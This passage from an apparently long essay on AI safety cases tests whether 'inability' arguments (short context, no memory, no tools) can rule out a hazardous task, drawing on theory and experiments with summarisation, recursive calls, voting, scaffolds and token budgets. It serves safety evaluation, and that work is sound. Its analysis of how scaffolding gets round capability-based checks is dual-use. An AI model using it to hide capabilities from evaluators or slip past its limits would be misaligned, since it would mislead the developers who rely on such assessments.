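2. The program looks up the symbol under the head and inserts it into the prompt.
3. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction in which to move the head, and the name of the next instruction.
4. The program saves all this in the store and starts again, unless the next instruction is to halt.

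Each prompt is a few dozen lines long, no matter how much tape the store holds. In the server example, this means the total record T can grow without limit while w, the largest stretch of text any step needs in view, stays the same.

The machine Schuurmans chose has 15 states and two symbols, and it is universal, meaning it can simulate any other Turing machine given a suitable starting tape. He tested Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an existing Google model, on all 29 possible cases without changing its weights, and it gave the right reply every time. Because these cases cover every step the machine can take, and the model always gave its most likely reply, the simulation stays correct for as long as it runs.

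The demonstration was fragile. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable results from "if, then, else" instructions, so he rewrote them without the "else". The program around the model could also have supplied the computational power, although he restricted it to simple pattern matching that a finite automaton can do. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), still treats reliance on an outside program as a weakness and argues that universality doesn't require one. A model with a fixed-size window is only a finite automaton, so without an outside program the growing text has to serve as the memory.

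The kind of store also affects what an agent can compute. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, analyses agents that split a task into sub-tasks, only move forward, and never rewrite earlier results. Under his assumptions, they have the power of a pushdown automaton, whose only memory is a stack that it must use from the top. They become universal if they can rewrite their records, or if they can look up their own past work with queries that keep track of where they are. *Neural Paging* (2026) states the remaining conditions: the store must grow with the input, and retrieval must meet a requirement that the paper specifies. An agent that can edit and search ordinary files seems to meet these requirements. A developer who claims that a system has no usable memory should therefore say exactly what it can write, change and look up.

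Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed numerical precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. This is consistent with the earlier positive results, which let precision grow with the length of the text. They also show that in a transformer with L layers, changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens shifts the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, so the influence of any single token fades as the text gets very long. However, they show that an agent built from finite-precision transformers, a memory and a few simple tools can simulate any Turing machine.

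Hazardous tasks don't need unlimited storage, which no real system has. The server system's 50 million tokens come to about 200 megabytes of plain text, at roughly four characters per token.

### Parts that are safe only apart

Neither a finite automaton nor a passive store is universal on its own, but the two together are. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves more generally that components can have a dangerous capability together that none of them has alone.

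In his model, a system starts with a set of capabilities and gains others through rules, each of which may require several capabilities at once. A set is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never produces a forbidden capability. Suppose one component has capability u₁, another has u₂, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce the forbidden capability f. Each component is safe alone because it lacks one of the capabilities the rule requires, but combining them produces f.

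Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new, and that logicians and security researchers have long known of such cases. The theorem proves less than its title might suggest, because it shows only that joining two safe components can produce an unsafe system, not how often that happens. The model has no probabilities, and no way for a monitor to block a rule once its conditions hold. Another of the paper's theorems, that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, fails on this example, because u₂ adds one capability to an empty set but two to a set that already contains u₁.

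The central result is still correct, and it is enough to show that a common shortcut fails. A developer might test a model without tools, find that it can't run the servers, and then check that the payment service can't run them either. Both findings could be true, and the developer still wouldn't know whether the model can run the servers when it is connected to the payment service.

### Two hundred and fifty hand-overs

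The theorems assume that every step goes right. The server system risks failure each time a window fills up and it must pass on what the next window needs. A month of work involves about 250 of these handovers. If each succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%.

Redundancy can make success much more likely. Suppose three copies make every hand-over and the system takes the majority result each time. If the copies fail independently, a hand-over succeeds with probability 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997, and the whole task succeeds about 93% of the time. If the system instead ran the whole task three times and voted once at the end, it would get a correct majority only about 2% of the time.

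The 93% figure depends heavily on the copies failing independently. Copies of one model that read the same notes will tend to misread them in the same way, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that all three make. The table shows what happens if some of the 1% failure rate comes from causes that affect every copy at once.

| Set-up | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| One copy, 99% per hand-over | 8% |
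| Vote of three, no shared failures | 93% |
| Vote of three, a tenth of failures shared | 73% |
| Vote of three, half of failures shared | 28% |
| Vote of three, all failures shared | 8% |
| One copy, 99.9% per hand-over | 78% |
| One copy, 99% per hand-over, million-token window (50 hand-overs) | 60% |

The assumption that one failure ruins everything may be too strict or too lenient. A system that loses an invoice might notice the gap and ask for another copy, while a false entry that nobody notices could make every later hand-over less reliable. Qiao and colleagues gave three language models arithmetic problems and compared single answers with splitting the work into steps and using an outside memory. Splitting the work sometimes did no better on short problems, because one wrong step spoils the result. But it was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate on the longest ones.

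Even the 8% is poor grounds for a rule-out argument. Someone who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 57% chance of at least one success. The figure is also no longer low if hand-overs become somewhat more reliable or windows somewhat longer while the system is deployed.

### Trained models and costs

Most of these theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Schuurmans did use a trained model, but he tested it on 29 short prompts, which is very different from keeping a month of accounts. Qiao and colleagues show that, under their conditions, random training has zero probability of producing a transformer that is exactly right on inputs of every length. This offers little reassurance, since no hazardous task requires being right at every length. Only experiments can show how reliable a particular model is over a long task.

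The other gap is running time. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice. Schuurmans's construction needs one call to the model for every step on the tape, so at one call per second a billion steps would take about 32 years, whereas an ordinary processor can do a billion simple operations in about a second. A developer could fairly argue that nobody will run a hazardous task this way, but that argument holds only while the system cannot execute code. A model that can execute code can write a program once and have a processor run it.

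## Experiments that extend context and memory

Researchers can test whether a workaround can replace a longer context window or a memory by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only the text that reaches it. If the model now succeeds at a task it used to fail, the surrounding software caused the earlier failure. Most comparisons published since late 2025 count against arguments that these limits rule out a hazardous task, but the workarounds fail in specific ways that a developer could cite.

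### The usable window

Models get worse well before their context windows are full, which is the best experimental support for the claim that a model's context is too short for a task. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' performance fell by a roughly constant amount each time the input length doubled. Beyond that, some models declined much more than others. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens and found that longer inputs made them significantly worse at following a changing state and at learning patterns.

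The decline can start early. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev, a model that chooses from a constrained set of outputs, was right 93.5% of the time on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% of the time at around 20,000. The longer inputs had different questions, which may have been harder. But Jev and two ordinary language models did worse on longer inputs in other tests too, and all three made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

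A model's performance on long inputs depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the length of the input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) used synthetic inputs of about 128,000 tokens. Several frontier models did well on the easier versions, but their scores fell sharply as the questions became harder.

A developer could therefore base the argument on the effective window, which is smaller than the nominal one and depends on the task. If the server-running system can use only 50,000 tokens well, its month of work involves 1,000 hand-overs instead of 250. However, the same decline in accuracy gives everyone else a reason to keep inputs short. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent software now routinely replaces old context with a summary long before the window is full, to avoid this decline.

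### Keeping the input outside the window

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, never put the long input into the model's window at all. Their software works as follows:

1. It loads the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to reach the rest.
2. The model writes code that can print a passage, search for a word, or cut the text into pieces and call a language model on each piece.
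3. The session saves the results in further variables and shows the model only a short extract of whatever the code printed, so the model's own window fills slowly.
4. The loop ends when the code sets a variable that holds the answer, which can itself be longer than the window.

They compared this method with GPT-5 alone, which has a window of 272,000 tokens, and with an agent that summarised its context whenever the window filled up. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

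| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Summarising agent | Recursive calls, one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a codebase | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 (input too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Labelling and counting nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
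| Comparing nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The recursive system used a second, smaller model, GPT-5-mini, for calls on the pieces. That model is weaker than GPT-5, so it is unlikely to have supplied an ability that GPT-5 lacked. The summarising agent used the still smaller GPT-5-nano to write its summaries, which probably weakened that baseline.

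For the document task, the input was 22 to 40 times as long as the context window, and the workaround cost about a dollar. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 without recursion when the experimenters put the documents in a file it could search. If a system can search files, then the claim that a task is impossible because its materials don't fit in the window is very weak.

In the pairs task, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, yet the work still broke up into small calls. So a step that compares everything with everything does not always push w, the largest stretch of text that any step needs in view, towards the length of the whole record, as it seemed earlier that it might. One way to split the work is to have a model label each entry separately and then compare the labels in ordinary code. For the server system's 50 million tokens, labelling in pieces of 20,000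 tokens would take 2,500 calls. If labels were not enough and a model had to read every pair of pieces side by side, the work would take about 3.1 million calls and 125 billion tokens of reading. The expense would be a serious obstacle, though it would not make the task impossible, and a developer who relied on it would have to show that labels are not enough.

GPT-5 failed the pairs task even though the text filled less than an eighth of its context window, so a longer window would not obviously have helped. OpenCode scored only 4.8 on the task, even with the text in a file. Zhang and colleagues' software scored 58.0 when the model could write code to work on the stored text and call a model on pieces of it. Without these recursive calls it still scored 43.9, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them.

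Recursion can also lower scores. With Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, the score on the labelling and counting task fell from 48.0 with one level of calls to 26.0 with two, because the model often wrote faulty code and the extra level multiplied the faults. On a test of long reasoning, recursive calls raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but cut its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding hints on how to divide up the problems then raised the mathematics score to 32.0%. Without those few lines of prompt, a tester would have seen what looked like a large inability in mathematics.

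### Summarising and starting again

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested a simpler method. When a conversation passes a set length, the model writes a summary of where the task stands, and the software starts a new conversation that contains only the original task and the summary. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, with limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, and compared each run with one that kept the full history.

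Accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Claude and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT. Each model lost more than two points in at most 5 of the 22 settings. Belcak and colleagues estimate that costs fell by a factor of two to nine, assuming the provider sets up its machines to serve only short windows.

An extreme version of the experiment allowed only one action per conversation before the model had to write its summary. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 84.4% to 82.4% on 500 real software bugs, and from 87.6% to 84.3% on 89 command-line tasks, where the drop amounts to three tasks. Claude did no worse on either set of tasks. The longest context in any run shrank from 130,000–200,000 tokens to 15,000–37,000.

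These results are weaker evidence about very long tasks than they look. Even with the full history, the median run peaked at only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, so most of the tasks never needed a long window. Still, the single-action runs contain enough hand-overs to give a rough estimate of how often one fails. If a run on the software bugs takes about 20 actions, GPT's two-point drop amounts to a loss of about 0.12% per hand-over. At that rate, and if nothing else went wrong, the server system would get through 250 hand-overs about 74% of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, because a two-point difference on 500 tasks may be chance and doing a month of accounts is a different task from fixing a software bug. But the 74% estimate is far above the 8% that follows from assuming 99% reliability per hand-over.

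Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much worse results in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through, and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It finished the task only 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

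The two sets of results probably differ because the second test is harsher. The software tasks had short histories, averaging 2,300 tokens at the earliest stopping point, so the summary had to fit into about 230. The agent also got no more actions than the original run had left, so repeating even a little work could make it fail. Summarising may not have caused the whole shortfall, since an agent that has solved a task three times may still fail the fourth time. Chen and colleagues tested severe compression with a tight limit on actions, and someone attempting a hazardous task might face neither.

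The failure analysis is more useful to a developer than the headline score. Some summaries left out something important, and the agent then tended to redo finished work until its actions ran out. Others distorted the state of the task, for instance by presenting a tentative finding as settled, and these appeared more often in runs that ended early with a wrong result. More time would help with omissions but much less with distortions, because nothing in the new conversation shows that the summary is false.

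A failure rate measured with one summariser may not hold for another. *CompactionRL* (2026) found that replacing only the model that writes the summaries made a large difference to success on software tasks. It also describes a way to train models to write summaries, so a developer should expect summaries to improve during the deployment window.

### Notes and saved files

A fixed-size summary can't always hold everything an agent will need, however skillfully it is written. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent with a tool that tosses coins. If someone may later ask for the result of any toss, the agent must eventually fail, because a bounded summary can't record an unbounded series of random results. They propose having the software save every message and giving the agent a tool to search the log. The idea of adding layers of memory to the software around a model goes back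 at least to MemGPT (2023).

Files can serve as memory even when nobody set them up for that purpose. Chen and colleagues restarted software tasks partway through, giving the agent the code as it stood at the stopping point but no history or summary. When restarted three quarters of the way through, the agent succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% when it had to start from the original code with the same number of actions left. Adding a summary at the earliest stopping point did not improve the success rate, which was 66.7% without one and 64.0% with one. Summaries mattered much more in web research, where the agent's findings existed only in the conversation. The success rate there fell from 52.9% at the earliest stopping point to 34.6% at the latest.

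Switching off a memory feature may do little to support a claim that a system "has no memory" if the system can still write to a folder that survives the session. The hypothetical server system would leave configuration files, logs and receipts on every machine it rented. A developer would have to show that the system could not read them later.

*EdgeBench* (2026) measured the value of accumulated experience over a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, either continuously, keeping its files and the feedback on its attempts, or in six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. Memory helped, but the best attempts without memory of earlier ones still scored about 84% as high as the continuous runs.

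The same work includes the best recent evidence that a longer window helps even when the model can save files and notes. On 42 tasks, with both versions able to do so, Opus 4.8 with a million-token window beat the same model with a 200,000-token window by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 points after twelve. A gap of about five points is a reason to expect a somewhat lower success rate from the shorter window, but it does not show that the shorter window makes any task impossible.

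### A million steps

The experiments so far involve at most hours of work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reached far more steps by choosing a very simple task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models working in one long run succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

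Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small, fairly cheap model, for every move. Each prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded replies that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format. It collected further replies until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next call. The system completed all the moves without an error.

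Voting is what made this possible. If a single reply is right with probability p, errors are independent, and wrong replies all agree with each other (the worst case), then requiring a lead of k votes over s steps gives a chance of complete success of

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If each step is correct with probability p = 0.999, a system without voting has no realistic chance of completing a million steps without error, whereas requiring a three-vote lead at each step raises the chance to 99.9%. This requires at least three calls per step, or over three million in total. For a given reliability, the total compute grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because long answers rarely match one another exactly.

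When the software tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than they would have been if their errors were independent. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The earlier worry about shared errors was therefore justified, although in this case the crude filter of discarding badly formatted replies was enough to deal with them.

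The puzzle is an unusually favourable case. The experimenters supplied the strategy, so the model had nothing to plan. The positions of the 20 disks record everything that matters, so w stays tiny however long the task runs, and votes can be compared by exact match. Few hazardous tasks are like this throughout. The server system could vote on which invoice to pay next, but three copies would not write identical notes about a supplier dispute, and somebody would have to decide when two notes count as the same. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could make that judgement, but this would introduce errors of its own.

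The experiment rules out a general argument from task length. A small model without tools, memory or a long context window carried out a million dependent steps without a mistake, although in 2025 it had seemed safe to say that no current model could.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

A more recent comparison tested a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The score reflects how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's results under two harnesses. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every provider, that lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which summarises long conversations and preserves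 the model's private reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot read.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
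| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points to more than 80, and the adapter cost less every time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the standard harness with maximum effort.

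Since the same model played the same games, a lack of skill in the weights cannot explain the low scores. This is enough to discredit an inability argument that relies on the standard score. The comparison does not show which feature of the adapter was responsible, because the adapter both kept the reasoning and summarised the conversation. It also does not compare memory with no memory, since the standard harness allows notes. The model may simply have been better at using a format that its developer had prepared it for.

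An earlier test by OpenAI has the same problem. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens, when the company turned on the same two features. According to OpenAI, the official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI adds that its models learn in training to rely on reasoning that stays in the conversation, which supports familiarity as an explanation for the gain as much as it supports memory.

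The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's response that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that comparisons between models are fair. This is a good reason for a public ranking. A rule-out argument needs results that include those settings, because a harness that handicaps every model equally still understates what the model in question can do, and someone who wants the hazardous task done will use whatever harness works best.

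### What remains of the two arguments

To argue that a model's context is too short for a hazardous task, a developer has to identify a step that needs more text in view than the model can use well, and then show that searching, labelling, summarising and recursive calls all fail to break it up. Comparing the length of the task with the length of the window is not enough. None of these experiments found such a step in a hazardous task, but none was looking for one. Belcak and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that short contexts suffice for every task, so a developer who has analysed a specific step could still be right.

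The argument that a system cannot perform a task because "it has no memory" holds if the system can get back only a summary of limited size from what it wrote, and the task depends on details that such a summary must lose. The coin-toss example shows that this limit can be strict. But a searchable log removes it, and a shared folder or a user who pastes in last week's conversation may also do so. The argument can hold for a closed deployment, provided that the developer has checked every route by which old text could return.

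A weaker claim is that the system would probably lose or corrupt something essential during the task. The evidence supports this for some systems and tasks, especially where findings exist only in the conversation and nobody checks the notes. But estimated failure rates vary so much with the summariser, the budget and the use of voting that a developer cannot use one from a published benchmark. To measure the rate for the server system, the developer would have to give it a searchable store and the best available summariser, run it for several days on harmless accounts, and count the false entries it failed to catch.

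## Experiments that add tools, interfaces and other scaffolding

A tool can change both the text that reaches a model and what the model's output does in the world, whereas a searchable log or a better summary changes only the text. Researchers were measuring the value of tools well before the current generation of models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects the early results.

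Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge test may mean very different things, so improvements are compared using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then adds an enhancement, such as a calculator or a better prompt. If training a model to reach the same score without the enhancement would take compute C′, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score on that test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

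The gain from tools can vary a lot between tests. Toolformer is a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. It showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had the translator.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as using over 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using over 20 times would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute. On that estimate, 1% would be $500,000, and the 0.01% that some enhancements needed would be $5,000. Enhancements could increase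 the compute needed to run a model by a much larger proportion. One agent design let GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 at programming, but used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own, and they put little confidence in any single figure. Inventors of a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. A gain can also be high because extra training barely improves the score on that test, even if the enhancement doesn't improve it much either. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, so the multiples don't apply to current systems.

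The unit also fails in the case that matters for arguments about missing tools. No amount of extra training lets a bare language model browse the web or execute code, so C′ doesn't exist and the gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures that start before a model reaches dangerous capabilities. This buffer, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, works better for gradual gains than for a newly connected tool.

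### Scaffolds that models write

While people designed the scaffolds in that review, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested scaffolds designed by AI models. In each of 72 runs, a "builder" model wrote a scaffold for a "target" model whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks came from four tests of reasoning about what other people believe and want. The builder received 195 questions with their answers and could try its scaffold on them before submitting it. The experimenters then ran the scaffold on 3,900 questions that the builder had not seen.

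The main target, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 49% without a scaffold. Over 57 scaffolded runs it averaged 76%, and the best run reached 91%. Every scaffolded run beat the unscaffolded score, and many beat the 62% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without a scaffold. This took little trial and error, since the median builder evaluated its work on the sample questions five times. GPT-5.4-mini also gained 17 to 22 points when it wrote its own scaffolds, so a stronger builder was not essential.

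Much of the improvement came from code that answered questions in the model's place. In one run that scored 88%, code and fixed rules answered essentially all the questions, so the score is hardly evidence about GPT-5.4-mini, though it does count against a safety claim about the whole system. But the builders had 195 examples with known answers, from short tests regular enough for fixed rules to work. Few people attempting a hazardous task would have that advantage.

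The stronger target gained less. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini improved by 26 points on average, while Gemini-3.5-flash rose by 11 points, from 76% to 87%. Scaffolds lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, mostly where it already did well. Qian and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on headroom, or how far the target's unaided score falls short of perfect.

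That is partly because a model that already gets 98% of the questions right can gain at most two percentage points. But a rule-out argument concerns a task that the model supposedly can't do, where it still has a lot of room to improve. A developer therefore can't infer from this study that scaffolding will matter less for hazardous tasks as models improve.

### One scaffold against another

The best evidence that scaffolding matters less than people fear comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work autonomously. METR (2024) ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks. With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of tasks, and the version OpenAI had trained further succeeded on 30%. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and handling images, along with a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions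 at each step. These additions raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. With the same model, two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

METR's simplest scaffold already let the model run shell commands and Python. A shell can edit files without a dedicated editing tool, so much of what METR added made actions easier rather than making new ones possible. The modest gain is therefore weak evidence about a model with no tools. METR also expected substantial room for improvement.

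A more recent comparison also found no clear benefit from changing scaffolds. METR (2026) compared its usual general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's usual scaffolds in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

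Codex may have been at a disadvantage because people normally use it interactively. GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also re-scored some runs because its scoring code had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. Those runs would have counted as failures of the model if no one had read the transcripts.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. Starace ran five models under three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another wrote a plan before starting work, and a third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5.

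One of Starace's preregistered predictions was that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, the opposite was true on the harder questions, where Opus, the most capable, had the largest gap between scaffolds. This counts against the idea that headroom always shrinks as models improve, but it is one study by a single researcher, who switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money.

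The 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a defect in the software connecting the models to their providers. If those runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points, because the defect mostly affected the two scaffolds that worked better. The simple loop also had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a tester who had used only the simple loop would have underestimated Opus.

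The two sets of results can both be right. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a scaffold may help some models a great deal but do little for others, or even hinder them. In some cases, a model needed a hundred times as much computation to get the same result with one scaffold as with another. METR's null results reasonably suggest that replacing one competent coding scaffold with another won't greatly change what a model can do. They can't show that a model with no tools would stay harmless if given a shell, because every scaffold in the comparison had one.

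### Larger budgets

Scaffolding also sets how many tokens a system may use and how many answers it may submit. These limits are among the easiest to remove, since anyone willing to pay can raise them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these limits on seven benchmarks. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, raised the token limits far above the usual levels, summarised old context when it grew long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gain from the typical published token budget to the larger one. Where published budgets vary, it uses the upper end of the range.

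| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

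The gains also varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because testers already allow large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times the usual budget hardly helped. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even this result doesn't rule out larger gains with other scaffolds or tools.

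On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. On the mathematics and command-line tasks, this feedback had no statistically significant effect. An experiment that withholds feedback may therefore understate what a system could do on a hazardous task that provides it, such as one where a program visibly works or fails. The experiment may be more accurate for tasks where success is hard to recognise.

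In AISI's cybersecurity tests, success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but found that some models used a large budget much better than others. Newer models generally gained more from extra tokens, so on hard tasks a fixed budget may understate models' abilities more as models improve. Qian and colleagues found the opposite pattern on tests that the stronger model had nearly mastered.

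METR's fourfold increase in the token budget for Opus 4.5 may have had little effect because 8 million tokens were already enough for most tasks it could do. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The hypothetical server system would produce 50 million tokens of records in a month. Even if the cap counted each token only once, a test capped at 8 million would end before the fifth day was over, leaving the remaining 25 days untested.

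### Giving a text model something to act with

Most of these comparisons start with a system that can already act, whereas a rule-out argument based on a restricted action space starts with one that can take no actions or only a few harmless ones. The effect of removing that restriction depends on what receives the system's text output.

Adding a computer interface makes the largest difference for the least work, but the system still needs the skill to use it. Davidson and colleagues describe tests from 2023 in which agents built on the language models of the time had the tools for tasks such as setting up software on a rented server. The agents generally managed the easiest tasks, like searching a computer's files for a password, but none completed the harder ones, so a missing tool was not their only obstacle. A developer could make the same point about a current system only after giving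 it the tools and watching it fail, and the argument would then be about skill.

A language model's text output can also control laboratory equipment. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Boiko and colleagues that connected several instances of GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. Given a single high-level request, the system could search the web and the robot's documentation, write code to control the hardware, and carry out chemical experiments. It also wrote instructions for human handlers, who did work that the robot could not. On its own, GPT-4 could only have described the experiments.

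The robot can do only what its hardware allows, so its action space is much narrower than a shell's. This gives a developer better grounds for claiming a limit, provided that the system has no access to other equipment. A commercial laboratory that accepts orders by email would widen the action space again for any system that can send email and pay. The limit would then depend more on whether the laboratory checks its orders than on the model.

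People are the most flexible substitute for a missing tool because they can carry out instructions that no machine accepts, but they can also misread the instructions, skip steps or lack the practice to do them well. Hong and colleagues published the best test of this, a randomised trial, in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work on biology tasks in a physical laboratory, either with help from mid-2025 language models or with ordinary internet resources only. The primary endpoint was completing a core set of tasks, which 5.2% of those with the models did, compared with 6.6% of those without.

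The models couldn't do physical work themselves, and having novices do it for them didn't readily make up for that. This is evidence for the action-space argument and against the assumption that a model that can explain a procedure can get it done through any willing person. Some laboratory skill comes from practice, which a written explanation may not replace.

The trial's estimate is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The percentages fit 4 successes out of 77 with the models and 5 out of 76 without. Two more successes in the group with the models would have given it the higher success rate. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with the models to the rate without them runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate to about a fifth to the models nearly tripling it.

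A developer would also have to consider who the helper is. The trial recruited novices, and a trained technician following the same advice might do much better. Later models may give better advice or detect a helper's mistakes sooner. At a success rate of 5%, about five of every hundred novices who tried would succeed. The trial gives no reason to attribute those successes to the models, since the group without them did as well. But this supports a claim that the models added little, which is weaker than a claim that a novice with a model can't complete the work.

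### What a failed attempt proves

When a system fails at a task with a particular scaffold, the result shows that this scaffold did not work with that model and budget. It only makes it somewhat more likely that no scaffold would work, a much broader conclusion that a single success would refute.

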